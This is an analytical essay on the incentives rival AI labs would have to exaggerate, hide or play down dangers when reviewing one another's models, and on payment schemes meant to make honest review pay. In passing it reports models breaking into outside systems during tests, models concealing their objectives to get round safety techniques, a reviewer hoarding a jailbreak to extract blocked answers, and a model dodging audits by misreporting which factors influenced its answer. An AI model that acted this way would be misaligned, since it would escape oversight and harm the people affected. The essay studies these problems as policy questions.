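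Amodei's warning is right on one central point, regardless of who benefits from it. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. This became more important when Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached frontier-level performance, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported. But this does not prove that open models have done more harm than closed ones. The models that broke into outside systems during tests that summer were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

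Simple self-interest does not explain OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct either. OpenAI has an open model of its own, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, enlisted it to sign a letter supporting open weights. Its spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but did not call for a blanket ban. Anthropic had also backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would make developers submit to independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue violators. OpenAI endorsed a milder version without those provisions.

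Anthropic's support for the stricter bill is some evidence that the company is sincere, because the bill would impose costs on Anthropic too. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a large company can afford regular testing more easily than a small one. Amodei had also taken his position before the dispute, saying in 2025 that open-weight models were fine up to a certain scale and that he did not want a very powerful model to reach China through either theft or open release.

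### Anthropic's warning about DeepSeek

A warning about a single competitor is closer to what a rival reviewer would produce. In the February 2025 interview, Amodei said Anthropic had tested whether models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek would produce information about biological weapons that people could not easily find on Google or in textbooks. He called DeepSeek's model "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and said it had no blocks at all against producing such information. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quoted the remark.

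He had obvious reasons to say so. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek might now be able to train the strongest models, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can. He also wanted the United States to stop selling China the H20, a chip that DeepSeek could use to run its models. Chinese commentators noticed these motives. One WeChat account that ChinaTalk translated warned against people who use AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony", and another accused him of astonishing double standards.

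Those comments attacked Amodei's motives and offered no test in which DeepSeek's model, R1, had refused. The critics could have tested R1 themselves, because DeepSeek had published its weights. People outside the labs could not do that during a pre-release review.

Some further evidence supports his claim, though it comes from the same side. After a House hearing in June 2025, U.S. Congress (2025) published written answers, apparently Anthropic's, in which the company reported that R1 rarely refused dangerous national-security questions, compared with American models. It also said that an updated R1 was about six months behind the American frontier in most areas and generally behind Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 3.7 in cybersecurity. Both findings suited Anthropic because they made its competitor look unsafe and second-rate. That interest does not make the claims false, and they agree with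 what Amodei had said four months earlier.

None of this shows that Amodei exaggerated. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which would have removed the fault he criticized. He argued for restricting chips mostly because of how strong China's models might become, and he said a strong Chinese model was what mattered, whether or not its weights were public.

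### What restrains exaggeration

A lab that raises false alarms may lose credibility. If other testers repeat its work and find nothing, officials will take its next warning less seriously, even if that danger is real. A vague alarm is safer for the reviewer than a specific claim that others can test. If the developer strengthens its safeguards and no disaster follows, the reviewer can say the warning worked, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

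Retaliation may be a stronger deterrent. In the invented example, the reviewer gained $200 million by delaying a competitor for four weeks. If that competitor later cost the reviewer a similar amount by delaying its launch, the gain would disappear. But a lab with no major upcoming release has little to fear in the short term, and a trailing lab may reasonably decide it needs the time now. An angry developer may also retaliate against an honest warning, because it may not care whether the finding was true.

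The law also offers some protection. A developer could sue over a false statement that cost it sales, and competitors that agree to hold back a product risk an antitrust case, as the Hydrolevel case showed American industry. But a slanted report that contains only true statements would be much harder to challenge in court. If the reviewer warns a government privately, the developer may never see the exact warning. A set penalty for false alarms might deter more of them.

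Finally, alarm about one lab's model can spread to other labs' models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that the incident showed the need for stronger standards across the industry, and called for governments to require all frontier developers to secure their systems. A reviewer that exaggerated how well a competitor's model could hack could also face tougher rules at its own next launch, and its customers might ask whether its models could do the same. It would run less risk by exaggerating a danger that its own products do not share, such as open weights or a missing filter.

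## What a reviewer gains by hiding or playing down a rival's dangers

A reviewer that raises a false alarm gives the developer a claim to disprove and may draw scrutiny to its own models. Staying quiet avoids both problems. Sometimes a competitor would also earn more by saying little about a flaw or by not looking for one, but Musk's plan assumes that it will announce any flaw it finds.

Two of the motives for silence are documented. Anthropic has told investors that an accident at another lab could hurt its business, and company filings show that several AI companies have billions of dollars that depend on their competitors. The other motives are inferences from the companies' positions, since no lab has yet had a chance to act on them.

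### Leniency in return

Under Musk's plan, a lab that reviews a rival's model in March may have its own model reviewed in May, so it can gain by being lenient. Suppose Lab A finds that Lab B's new model will help plan a cyberattack if the user asks in a roundabout way, and describes this as a minor gap in the model's refusals. Lab B launches on time. Two months later, Lab B's testers find a similar problem in Lab A's model and describe it just as mildly, so Lab A launches on time too. The labs don't need an explicit agreement. Each only has to notice how the other treated it, and the arrangement can last as long as both expect to need the favour again.

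A lab with large fixed costs has much to gain from launching on time. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion for computing power to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It owes much of that money regardless of how much customers use its models. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If a harsh review frightened them, Anthropic's income could fall quickly while most of its bills stayed the same. Anthropic therefore has good reason to want gentle reviews from its rivals, and it might get them by reviewing those rivals gently.

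An explicit pact between labs to go easy on each other would be legally risky. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. But he also notes, while discussing a promise in OpenAI's charter, that a purely unilateral act lacks the agreement an antitrust case needs. If two labs went easy on each other without ever discussing it, a prosecutor might struggle to prove that they had an agreement.

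Antitrust law could discourage even an honest reviewer from speaking up. Felstead warns that an agreement among labs to pause when a model proves dangerous could look like an illegal restriction of output. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the reviewer not to tell a competitor to hold back its product.

### Stakes in a competitor

Some possible reviewers own part of the developer they would review. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both sell models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. Their Anthropic shares carry no votes, but Google's were worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Amazon also holds notes that could eventually raise its stake to 23.6%.

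Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

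Google's stake in Anthropic is worth far more than a reviewer might earn from a delay. In the hypothetical false alarm, the reviewer gained $200 million by holding up a competitor for four weeks. Google would lose about that much on its shares if its report lowered Anthropic's share price by just 0.14%.

Google could still gain from an alarming report about Anthropic, because it owns 13.4% of Anthropic but all of its own model, Gemini. If the report cut Anthropic's value by $1 billion, Google would lose $134 million on its shares, but it would gain overall if it won business worth more than that from Anthropic's departing customers. It would lose overall if most of those customers went to OpenAI, or if the report scared investors but no customers left. Google therefore has most reason to stay silent about dangers that would scare Anthropic's investors without bringing Google many customers.

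Google also sells Anthropic computing power. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses what it buys, so weak sales of Claude would threaten these payments only if Anthropic became unable to pay. Bad news would more easily reduce the fees that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep on Anthropic's sales through their cloud marketplaces. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through those marketplaces.

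Anthropic would feel similar pressure when reviewing a model from Google, one of its cloud providers. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that these providers might put their own computing needs, or other customers', ahead of Anthropic's.

Microsoft develops its own models but also has financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives it a particular reason to keep quiet about flaws that the two labs share. It owns about 27% of OpenAI and invested $5 billion in Anthropic in November 2025 (IT之家, *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元*, 2026). Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). If a scandal sent customers from OpenAI to Anthropic, Microsoft would recover part of its loss, but a scandal that drove customers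 away from both would be much worse for it.

Musk's own company has some of the largest contracts with its competitors. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pieces together the agreements from both companies' filings. The price was $1.25 billion a month in June, and by October the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total. SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Under Musk's plan, xAI's testers would be judging models made by two of their parent company's most important customers.

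A harsh review of Anthropic could put at risk the income SpaceX gets from renting it computing power. At the full rate, the agreements are worth about $37 billion a year to SpaceX, and either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. But SpaceX told the American financial regulator in June that it could easily rent the capacity to somebody else because such computing power is scarce.

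If SpaceX is right, Anthropic has more to fear from a quarrel. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could cut off the supply before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. SpaceX is also one of the few large customers that provide much of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's managers would have these risks in mind when deciding how strongly to word a report on xAI's next model.

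None of this reporting describes a case in which a stake or a contract changed a safety finding. These ties can also encourage a reviewer to be honest with the developer, because an investor with $147 billion at risk wants to know about a disastrous flaw and have it fixed before anyone else finds out. Google might do best by describing such flaws frankly to the developer while saying little about them in public.

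### When one lab's accident hurts the others

Labs share a reputation even when they have no money invested in each other. Ortutay reported that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, even if its own models had done no harm. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of when they warn investors, so the warning shows that Anthropic recognises the danger, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is.

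The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in summer 2026 did limited damage, and Anthropic still went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A disaster with many victims could have very different consequences. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

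The best reason to expect a rival reviewer to be strict is that an accident at one lab could bring harsh new rules for all of them, so each lab should want to catch the others' mistakes. Felstead argues that when labs collaborate on safety, including by testing one another's models, each gains a stake in the others' commitment to it, which gives them a shared incentive to keep standards high.

News of a flaw can do some of the same damage as an accident, which gives a reviewer a reason to warn the developer privately. Suppose a reviewer finds a flaw that has a 10% chance of causing a public disaster after release. The disaster would cost the reviewer $1 billion through new regulation and lost investment, but would also bring it $300 million of the developer's business, for a net loss of $700 million. A private warning would let the developer fix most of the problem and cut the chance of disaster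 to 2%. That reduction is worth 8% of $700 million, or $56 million, to the reviewer. A private message costs very little, so sending one is in the reviewer's financial interest.

Now suppose the developer will act only if the reviewer publishes the finding, and publishing would cost the reviewer $100 million by bringing more scrutiny to every lab. The reviewer would lose $44 million overall by publishing, so it would do better to keep quiet. If the disaster would cost the public $20 billion, publishing would save the public $1.6 billion on average, but the reviewer would receive none of that.

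Because an accident with a rival's model could hurt the reviewer too, the reviewer has reason to warn the developer privately and early if the developer is willing to listen and still has time to fix the problem. The reviewer has more reason to hide the danger if its own models have the same flaw, since publishing the finding would invite questions about them. The same is true if an accident seems unlikely, or if investigators would probably never trace one to the model. A lab about to raise money may also worry more about immediate bad publicity than about a later accident.

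### Letting the rival fail

In that example, the reviewer stood to win $300 million of the developer's business and still wanted to prevent the disaster. If it stood to win $1.2 billion instead, it would come out $200 million ahead after a disaster. Giving a private warning would then leave it $16 million worse off on average, even if the warning itself were free, because the disaster would become less likely. The reviewer would make more money by staying silent, letting the developer release the flawed model and selling its own product to the customers who left.

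A reviewer is probably most tempted to hide flaws that are serious for a rival's customers but unlikely to make governments act. If a rival's agent deletes a company's files, the company will probably blame that product and look for another. But if a rival's model helps somebody make a biological weapon, governments are likely to tighten the rules for the whole industry, including the reviewer.

The reviewer might share the embarrassment if people knew it had examined the model and missed the flaw. It could answer that two weeks was too short to find it. If several labs had reviewed the model, each could also point out that the others had missed the flaw. A reviewer with a large stake in the developer would gain much less from the failure, since it would lose money on its shares.

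### Keeping a weakness for later

A reviewer that finds a new jailbreak can exploit it only until the developer fixes it. If the reviewer keeps the jailbreak secret, it can use it after the release to get answers that the developer's safeguards would normally block, and perhaps train its own model on those answers. The reviewer could also protect its own models against the same jailbreak and advertise them as more secure, or give the jailbreak to a journalist in the week of its own next launch.

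Labs share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, which is some evidence against a motive to hide a rival's weaknesses. But when a jailbreak works on many companies' models, a lab that shares it gets help protecting its own. It gets no such benefit from reporting a weakness that affects only one competitor, so it may be more tempted to keep that secret. The secret might not stay useful for long, though, since outside researchers could find the same weakness soon after the release.

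### Saving effort

A lab could also do a poor review because a good one is expensive. This is probably the most common of these motives, since it requires no plan to harm or help the developer.

The computing cost is fairly modest. Under the June agreement that Cape Fear Advisors described, Anthropic was to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 AI chips (GPUs), or about $3,850 per chip. At that price, using 1,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $1.8 million. In the September version of Musk's plan, the developer's computers would run the model under review, so the reviewer would need chips mainly for its own testing tools. The big labs can afford this, but their engineers may still hesitate. Udinmwen reported that Musk warned SpaceX engineers that "wasting GPUs" is a firing offence, because Anthropic and Google pay billions to rent the same capacity.

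Expert time is harder to replace, and the reviewing lab may gain little by spending it on a careful review, which can look the same to outsiders as a shallow one. One reviewer might ask the model a few hundred standard questions while another spends two weeks on skilled attempts to defeat its safeguards, and both could report finding no serious danger.

### Why silence is harder to catch

A developer that wants to launch its model has a reason to object to a false alarm and something specific to check, so it will probably rerun the test if it can. It has no such reason to challenge a false all-clear, because that is the result it wanted. The reviewer will not correct its own report, and other labs may be hoping for similar leniency. Unless a government or an independent evaluator is also testing the model, nobody with access to it has much reason to object.

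An accident after release could reveal that the reviewer had missed something, but it would not prove bad faith. Suppose a careful, honest reviewer finds a serious flaw 60% of the time. It would still miss 40% of serious flaws, so a single miss is weak evidence of dishonesty. If its misses are independent, it would miss two flaws in a row 16% of the time and five in a row about 1% of the time. Five straight misses would be good grounds for suspicion, but the same lab would have to review five flawed models, and all five flaws would have to become public, which could take years. If a reviewer instead falsely claimed that a model had broken into a simulated network, the developer could test that claim within days.

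Honest reviewers may also miss dangers more often. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It added that its ability to measure alignment (how far its models behave as intended) "may decline as a result". If Anthropic has trouble assessing its own models, a competitor with only two weeks to review one could plausibly say that the model had fooled it.

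Playing down a danger is riskier for the reviewer than hiding it. If a report includes SecureBio's 2.1% refusal rate and calls it unimportant, other experts can see the number and disagree. A reviewer that leaves the number out avoids that argument, though its test records or some of its staff could still reveal the omission.

Confidentiality rules could also help a reviewer hide a danger without being caught. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The story appeared about a month after Amodei promised editorial independence. A developer would have even more reason to want this control when the reviewer is a competitor that could use its trade secrets. But if the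 developer can remove material from the review, readers who see no mention of a danger can't tell whether the reviewer kept quiet or the developer cut the finding.

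## When a biased report still carries information, and what makes honesty pay

A government that receives a rival's report often cannot tell whether the reviewer exaggerated, kept quiet or told the truth. It can still learn something from the report if it has a rough idea of how likely the reviewer is to be biased, and in which direction. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, and some have designed payments that would make honesty more profitable than lying.

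### How much a possible bias costs the reader

Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and an honest reviewer flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the reviewer would flag about 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model would then have a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 out of 170), up from 10% before the review.

An alarm is less informative if there is an even chance that the reviewer is an alarmist, meaning it flags every model whatever it finds. If honest reviewers examined 500 of the 1,000 models, they would flag 85, of which 40 would be dangerous. Alarmists examining the other 500 would flag them all, including 50 dangerous ones. If the government cannot tell the two types apart, a flagged model has only a 15% chance of being dangerous (90 out of 585).

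Clean reports lose value too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before review. If an honest reviewer clears it, that chance falls to 2.4%, a reduction of about three-quarters. If there is an even chance that the reviewer clears everything, it falls only to 6.6%, a reduction of about a third. The remaining risk is low in that case mainly because most models are safe to begin with.

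| What the government believes about the reviewer | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| It is honest | 47% | 2.4% |
| Even chance that it always raises the alarm | 15% | 2.4% |
| Even chance that it always clears the model | 47% | 6.6% |

The table also shows that a suspected bias weakens only the reports that fit it. In this example, a suspected alarmist that clears a model must be honest, so its clean report is as credible as any other reviewer's. A government should therefore give the most weight to a report that goes against the reviewer's interest.

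Whoever receives the report may not know what the reviewer's interest is. Google, for instance, is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its largest shareholders. A patient reviewer could also report honestly on several unimportant models to build up trust, then raise a false alarm about one that threatened its sales.

A reviewer would lose much of its credibility if a false alarm came to light. A government that had seen a 50% chance that the reviewer was honest would lower that to 9% after learning that a model the reviewer had flagged was safe. If the reviewer then flagged another model, the government would see only an 11% chance that it was dangerous, barely more than if nobody had reviewed it.

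### Judgements that nobody can check

The kind of finding also affects how far bias can distort a report. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of this kind of communication assume either that the sender has evidence it can withhold but not falsify, or that it makes claims nobody can verify, which economists call cheap talk. A safety report usually contains both. The record of a model breaking into a test network is evidence, but the reviewer's opinion that this makes the model too dangerous to release is closer to cheap talk.

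*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that unverifiable claims from a biased expert can still be informative, but only in broad categories. In a simple example, danger ranges from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The government wants the strength of its response to match the danger, and the reviewer wants a response 0.1 stronger than that. If the government believed exact figures, the reviewer would add 0.1 to each. The government would learn to subtract it, the reviewer would add more, and the figures would soon be useless.

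The reviewer can still credibly report one of two broad categories, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The government would respond to each report with the average for that category, 0.15 for low and 0.65 for high. A reviewer that found a danger of 0.2 would want a response of 0.3. It truthfully reports "low" because 0.15 is closer to what it wants than the 0.65 it would get by exaggerating.

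If the reviewer wanted a response 0.05 too strong, it could credibly use three categories. If it wanted a response 0.25 or more too strong, no category would be credible, and the government should ignore its report.

This theory applies to judgements of severity, such as how much SecureBio's 2.1% refusal rate matters. A reviewer that fears an industry-wide backlash after an accident shares some of the government's interest in getting the answer right, so its broad ratings may be useful. But if a reviewer profits from every extra week of delay, it wants the strongest response regardless of the danger, and the government learns nothing from its opinion on severity.

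### Evidence that a reviewer can withhold but not forge

Test logs and repeatable results give a reviewer less freedom to misreport. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. A sceptical buyer assumes anything the salesman withholds is bad. A salesman with excellent data will show it, so the buyer concludes that a silent salesman's data is less than excellent. A salesman with merely good data then has to show it too, or the buyer will think it is worse than it is. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of quality, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

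A government could treat reviewers the same way. It would assume that a missing biology result was bad if it suspected leniency, and that the missing results were reassuring if it suspected exaggeration.

Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman has withheld something, which in effect lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A government cannot verify that statement from a reviewer if it does not know which tests the reviewer ran.

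Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found that the salesman would show the most favourable ones. A reviewer could do the same to make a safe model look dangerous. If it ran 40 independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false positive, it would have about a 78% chance of getting at least three alarming results. It could then report three of them in a short summary without saying anything false. An official who read only the summary might be badly misled, because they would need to know about the other 37 tests to discount the three results.

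Silence is even harder to interpret when the reviewer may really have found nothing. In the theory in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), a sender with evidence can pretend to have none, and a sender without evidence cannot prove that it has none. The reader has to allow for both concealment and ignorance, so silence hurts the sender less than it would if the reader assumed the worst, as in Milgrom's model. A reviewer that found a flaw can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that missed it.

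### Whether more reviewers help

Giving each model several reviewers, as Musk's plan would, does not necessarily correct for bias. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) tested whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need the competition, and that it is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or badly informed one, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a related result: the whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one of the parties supplying information wants it known.

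If a developer and an alarmist rival both have the evidence, one of them always has a reason to disclose it. The rival wants people to know if the model is dangerous, and the developer wants them to know if it is safe. If the reviewer is lenient instead, neither party wants anyone to know that the model is dangerous.

Opposed interests also matter when the experts offer only opinions. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extended Crawford and Sobel's theory to two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn. If both lean in the same direction, the decision-maker gains nothing by consulting the more biased one as well. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both helps, unless both are extremists, in which case neither reveals anything. The 2001 published version adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

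Two trailing labs that would both profit from a delay are biased in the same direction. In the earlier example, two alarms from reviewers known to be honest would mean an 88% chance of danger, if their tests made independent errors. If each reviewer independently had a 50% chance of being an alarmist, the chance of danger would be 23%. But if the reviewers were equally likely to be both alarmists or both honest, it would be 15%, no higher than after a single alarm.

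Krishna and Morgan assume the experts have identical information, but real reviewers would run different tests. A second reviewer with the same bias could still contribute new evidence, even if its opinion added nothing.

Adding reviewers can also make each one less forthcoming, as Kartik and colleagues show. A lab that publishes a finding has to document it and may attract scrutiny of its own products. When disclosure has such drawbacks, a reviewer keeps quiet about evidence that only mildly helps its case, even though the reader will then assume something worse. If a second reviewer is also reporting, the first expects that report to correct part of the reader's mistake, so it has less reason to disclose. The reader can even end up worse off for consulting the second reviewer, including when the two reviewers have opposite interests.

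A cost of concealment has the reverse effect. The sender then hides evidence only when silence makes a better impression than the evidence would. A sender that expects a second sender to weaken that impression gains less by hiding. Kartik and colleagues give the example of the $70 million that the American road-safety regulator fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. If publishing costs the labs more than hiding does, a government that adds reviewers without penalising concealment may get less evidence from each of them.

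### How large a penalty would have to be

A penalty deters lying only if the reviewer expects to lose more from the penalty than it gains from the lie. If a false report is worth G and the chance of exposure is p, the penalty has to be larger than G/p. In the example of the delayed launch, the false alarm was worth $200 million. With a one-in-four chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $800 million.

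This assumes that a reviewer keeps its gain even after being caught. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper about AI agents that must justify their proposals, assumes instead that detection cancels the gain. The penalty then has to exceed only G(1−p)/p, or $600 million. But exposure after the four-week delay would not restore the developer's lost sales, so the higher figure applies unless someone checks the alarm very quickly.

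Hiding a danger is harder to expose, so the chance of exposure might be only one in fifty. If staying silent were worth $200 million to the reviewer, deterring it would take a penalty above $10 billion. Better checking would lower the required penalty, which halves each time the chance of exposure doubles, but audits cost money. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of choosing how often to audit each possible report, and a government could check clean reports and alarms at different rates.

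Large penalties can also silence honest reviewers. In the example, 53% of an honest reviewer's alarms are wrong because most models are safe. If the government fined the reviewer $800 million for each wrong alarm that was exposed, and each had a one-in-four chance of exposure, raising an alarm would cost it about $106 million on average, so it would do better never to raise one. The penalty therefore has to apply to reports that contradict the reviewer's own evidence, and enforcing it requires access to the reviewer's test records.

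### When mutual leniency breaks down

Two labs that go easy on each other can punish a breach without a regulator. A lab that exposes its rival's flaw gains e once, then loses c in each later round because the rival reviews it harshly in return. Later rounds count for less, partly because they may never happen. If δ is the weight the lab puts on the next round compared with this one, the later losses add up to c(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals c·δ/(1−δ). The labs stay silent as long as e is smaller than this total.

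With e = 10 and c = 2, a lab with δ = 0.9 would lose 18 in later rounds by exposing its rival, more than the 10 it would gain, so it keeps quiet. At δ = 0.8 it would lose only 8, so it speaks up. The gain and loss are equal when δ is about 0.83.

Frontier labs release models often and expect to keep reviewing one another, which suggests a high δ. δ would fall if a lab expected to drop out of the race or be bought, and e would rise if a launch threatened to take most of the reviewer's customers. The labs' silence is therefore likely to be most stable when the stakes are ordinary and to break when one lab is desperate. The formula also assumes that the developer knows who exposed it, since otherwise it cannot retaliate.

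A government could raise e by paying for the disclosure. At δ = 0.9, any reward above 8 would bring the total gain to more than 18 and end the silence.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Rewards can also depend on accuracy. The reviewer would give the probability of some event, such as the model helping to cause a serious cyberattack within a year, and face a penalty based on how wrong the forecast was. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

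A reviewer that believes the probability is 20% and says so has a 20% chance of a 0.64 penalty and an 80% chance of a 0.04 penalty, for an expected penalty of 0.16. If it says 60% instead, its expected penalty is 0.32 (20% of 0.16 plus 80% of 0.36). Any answer other than 20% raises its expected penalty above 0.16.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if it makes the honest answer the single best one. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists the quadratic rule among the three best-known strictly proper rules. The Brier score is a version of the quadratic rule.

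The financial penalty for a poor score must be large to outweigh what a reviewer gains by delaying a rival's launch. A reviewer that believes the risk is 20% but reports 60% adds 0.16 to its expected penalty, so if the delay is worth $200 million to it, each full penalty point would have to cost more than $1.25 billion to outweigh that gain.

A more basic problem is that if the government blocks the model because of the forecast, the event can no longer happen, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. A reviewer that honestly says 20% expects to pay 0.16 after the release, while one that says 95% and gets the model blocked pays nothing, so reviewers have a reason to exaggerate even without a commercial motive. The government could count a blocked model as harmless, but it would then charge reviewers the most for their strongest warnings, including the correct ones.

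Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on a university admissions committee, where a member who can veto a candidate can always make the outcome match a negative rating. Repairing a model also makes a forecast hard to check, because the forecast was about the version before the repair.

Scoring reports for accuracy can conflict with using them to make decisions, even if the government eventually learns the outcome. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) credits earlier research on markets and competitions with showing this. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an agent that is paid for accuracy but also wants its report to win approval. They show that the decision-maker can predict the distortion and allow for it.

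The same approach could work for a reviewer that would gain $200 million from a block. If each point of the forecast's score is worth $1.25 billion, overstating its belief by 40 percentage points costs the reviewer $200 million. A government that wanted to block models the reviewer thought at least 50% likely to cause harm could therefore require a forecast of 90%. A reviewer that believed 50% would find it just worthwhile to say 90%, but one that believed 40% would not. The government would have to know what the block was worth to the reviewer, which a lab has strong reason to hide, and it would still need an outcome to score the forecast against.

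Forecasts about tests can be checked even if the model's release is blocked. A reviewer could give the probability that a second team with the same access would reproduce its break-in, and the second team could settle this within days.

### Bounties for confirmed findings

A simpler scheme is to pay the reviewer a bounty for each danger that somebody else confirms, which gives a lazy or lenient reviewer a reason to look. In the example, an honest review has an 8% chance of catching a dangerous model. If the computing alone costs $1.8 million, as estimated earlier, the bounty would have to exceed $22.5 million to cover that cost on average.

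Bounties also tempt reviewers to submit weak findings in the hope that some will pass. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which an auditor earns a reward for each correct finding and pays a penalty for each false positive. With a bounty of $40 million and a penalty of $10 million, a baseless alarm with a 10% chance of confirmation would lose $5 million on average, while an honest alarm with a 47% chance would earn about $13.5 million.

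These sums might get a lazy reviewer to make an effort, but a $5 million loss would not deter one that expected to gain $200 million from a delay. They are also too small to matter much to an investor like Google, which would lose about $200 million if its report lowered Anthropic's share price by 0.14%.

It is hard to discourage reviewers from staying silent without encouraging them to exaggerate. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds the same problem in a different setting, where an AI model reports which factors influenced its answer. If auditors check factors in proportion to the influence the model reports, the model can avoid scrutiny by reporting no influence. Changing the rule to remove this incentive can reward the model for claiming that irrelevant factors mattered. The paper's mixed rule includes a minimum chance of an audit whatever the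 model reports. For rival review, this would mean checking some reports that claim no dangers, as well as the findings that reviewers submit for payment.

Paying for warnings could also speed up the race between labs. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses a lab whose warning about a dangerous capability also reveals something about its own research progress. A competitor may then make its next investment sooner. A subsidy for reporting increases the number of warnings, but it also makes each one more likely to trigger this response. Ding finds that adding a narrower confidential channel can greatly reduce the effect. In a rival review, a published finding would reveal the developer's progress, so the developer would bear much of the harm from faster competition while the reviewer collected the bounty.

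### Scoring reviewers against one another

Some judgements may never be testable against an outcome. A government could then compare the reviewers' reports, but it should not simply pay them to agree. In the example, a reviewer that finds a danger expects an honest second reviewer to flag the same model only 43% of the time. If it were paid for agreeing, it would earn more by hiding the danger.

The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues avoids this. Each reviewer reports what it found, and a central body converts the report into a forecast of what another reviewer will say. In the example, the forecast gives a 43% chance that the second reviewer raises an alarm if the first one does, and a 12% chance if the first one clears the model. The body then scores the forecast against the second reviewer's report.

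Under the Brier score, a reviewer that found a danger expects a penalty of 0.245 if it reports the danger and 0.343 if it hides it. Honesty is therefore its best choice, as long as it expects the second reviewer to be honest too.

Miller and colleagues suggest increasing the payments to outweigh conflicts of interest. In this example, lying adds only about 0.098 points to the expected penalty, so each point would have to cost more than $2 billion to offset a $200 million gain from lying. An honest reviewer that found nothing would then have a 12% chance of paying about $1.6 billion extra because another lab's test raised an alarm, and no lab would volunteer on those terms.

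The method works worst when the reviewers share a bias. It assumes that their observations are independent given the model's true danger, and that the other reviewers report honestly. If the second reviewer always raises the alarm, a reviewer that found nothing would face a penalty of 0.78 for saying so and only 0.33 for raising the alarm too. Labs that all wanted a delay would therefore do better by telling the same lie. Labs that used similar test harnesses could also miss the same danger, and the method would reward them for agreeing on a mistaken clean report.

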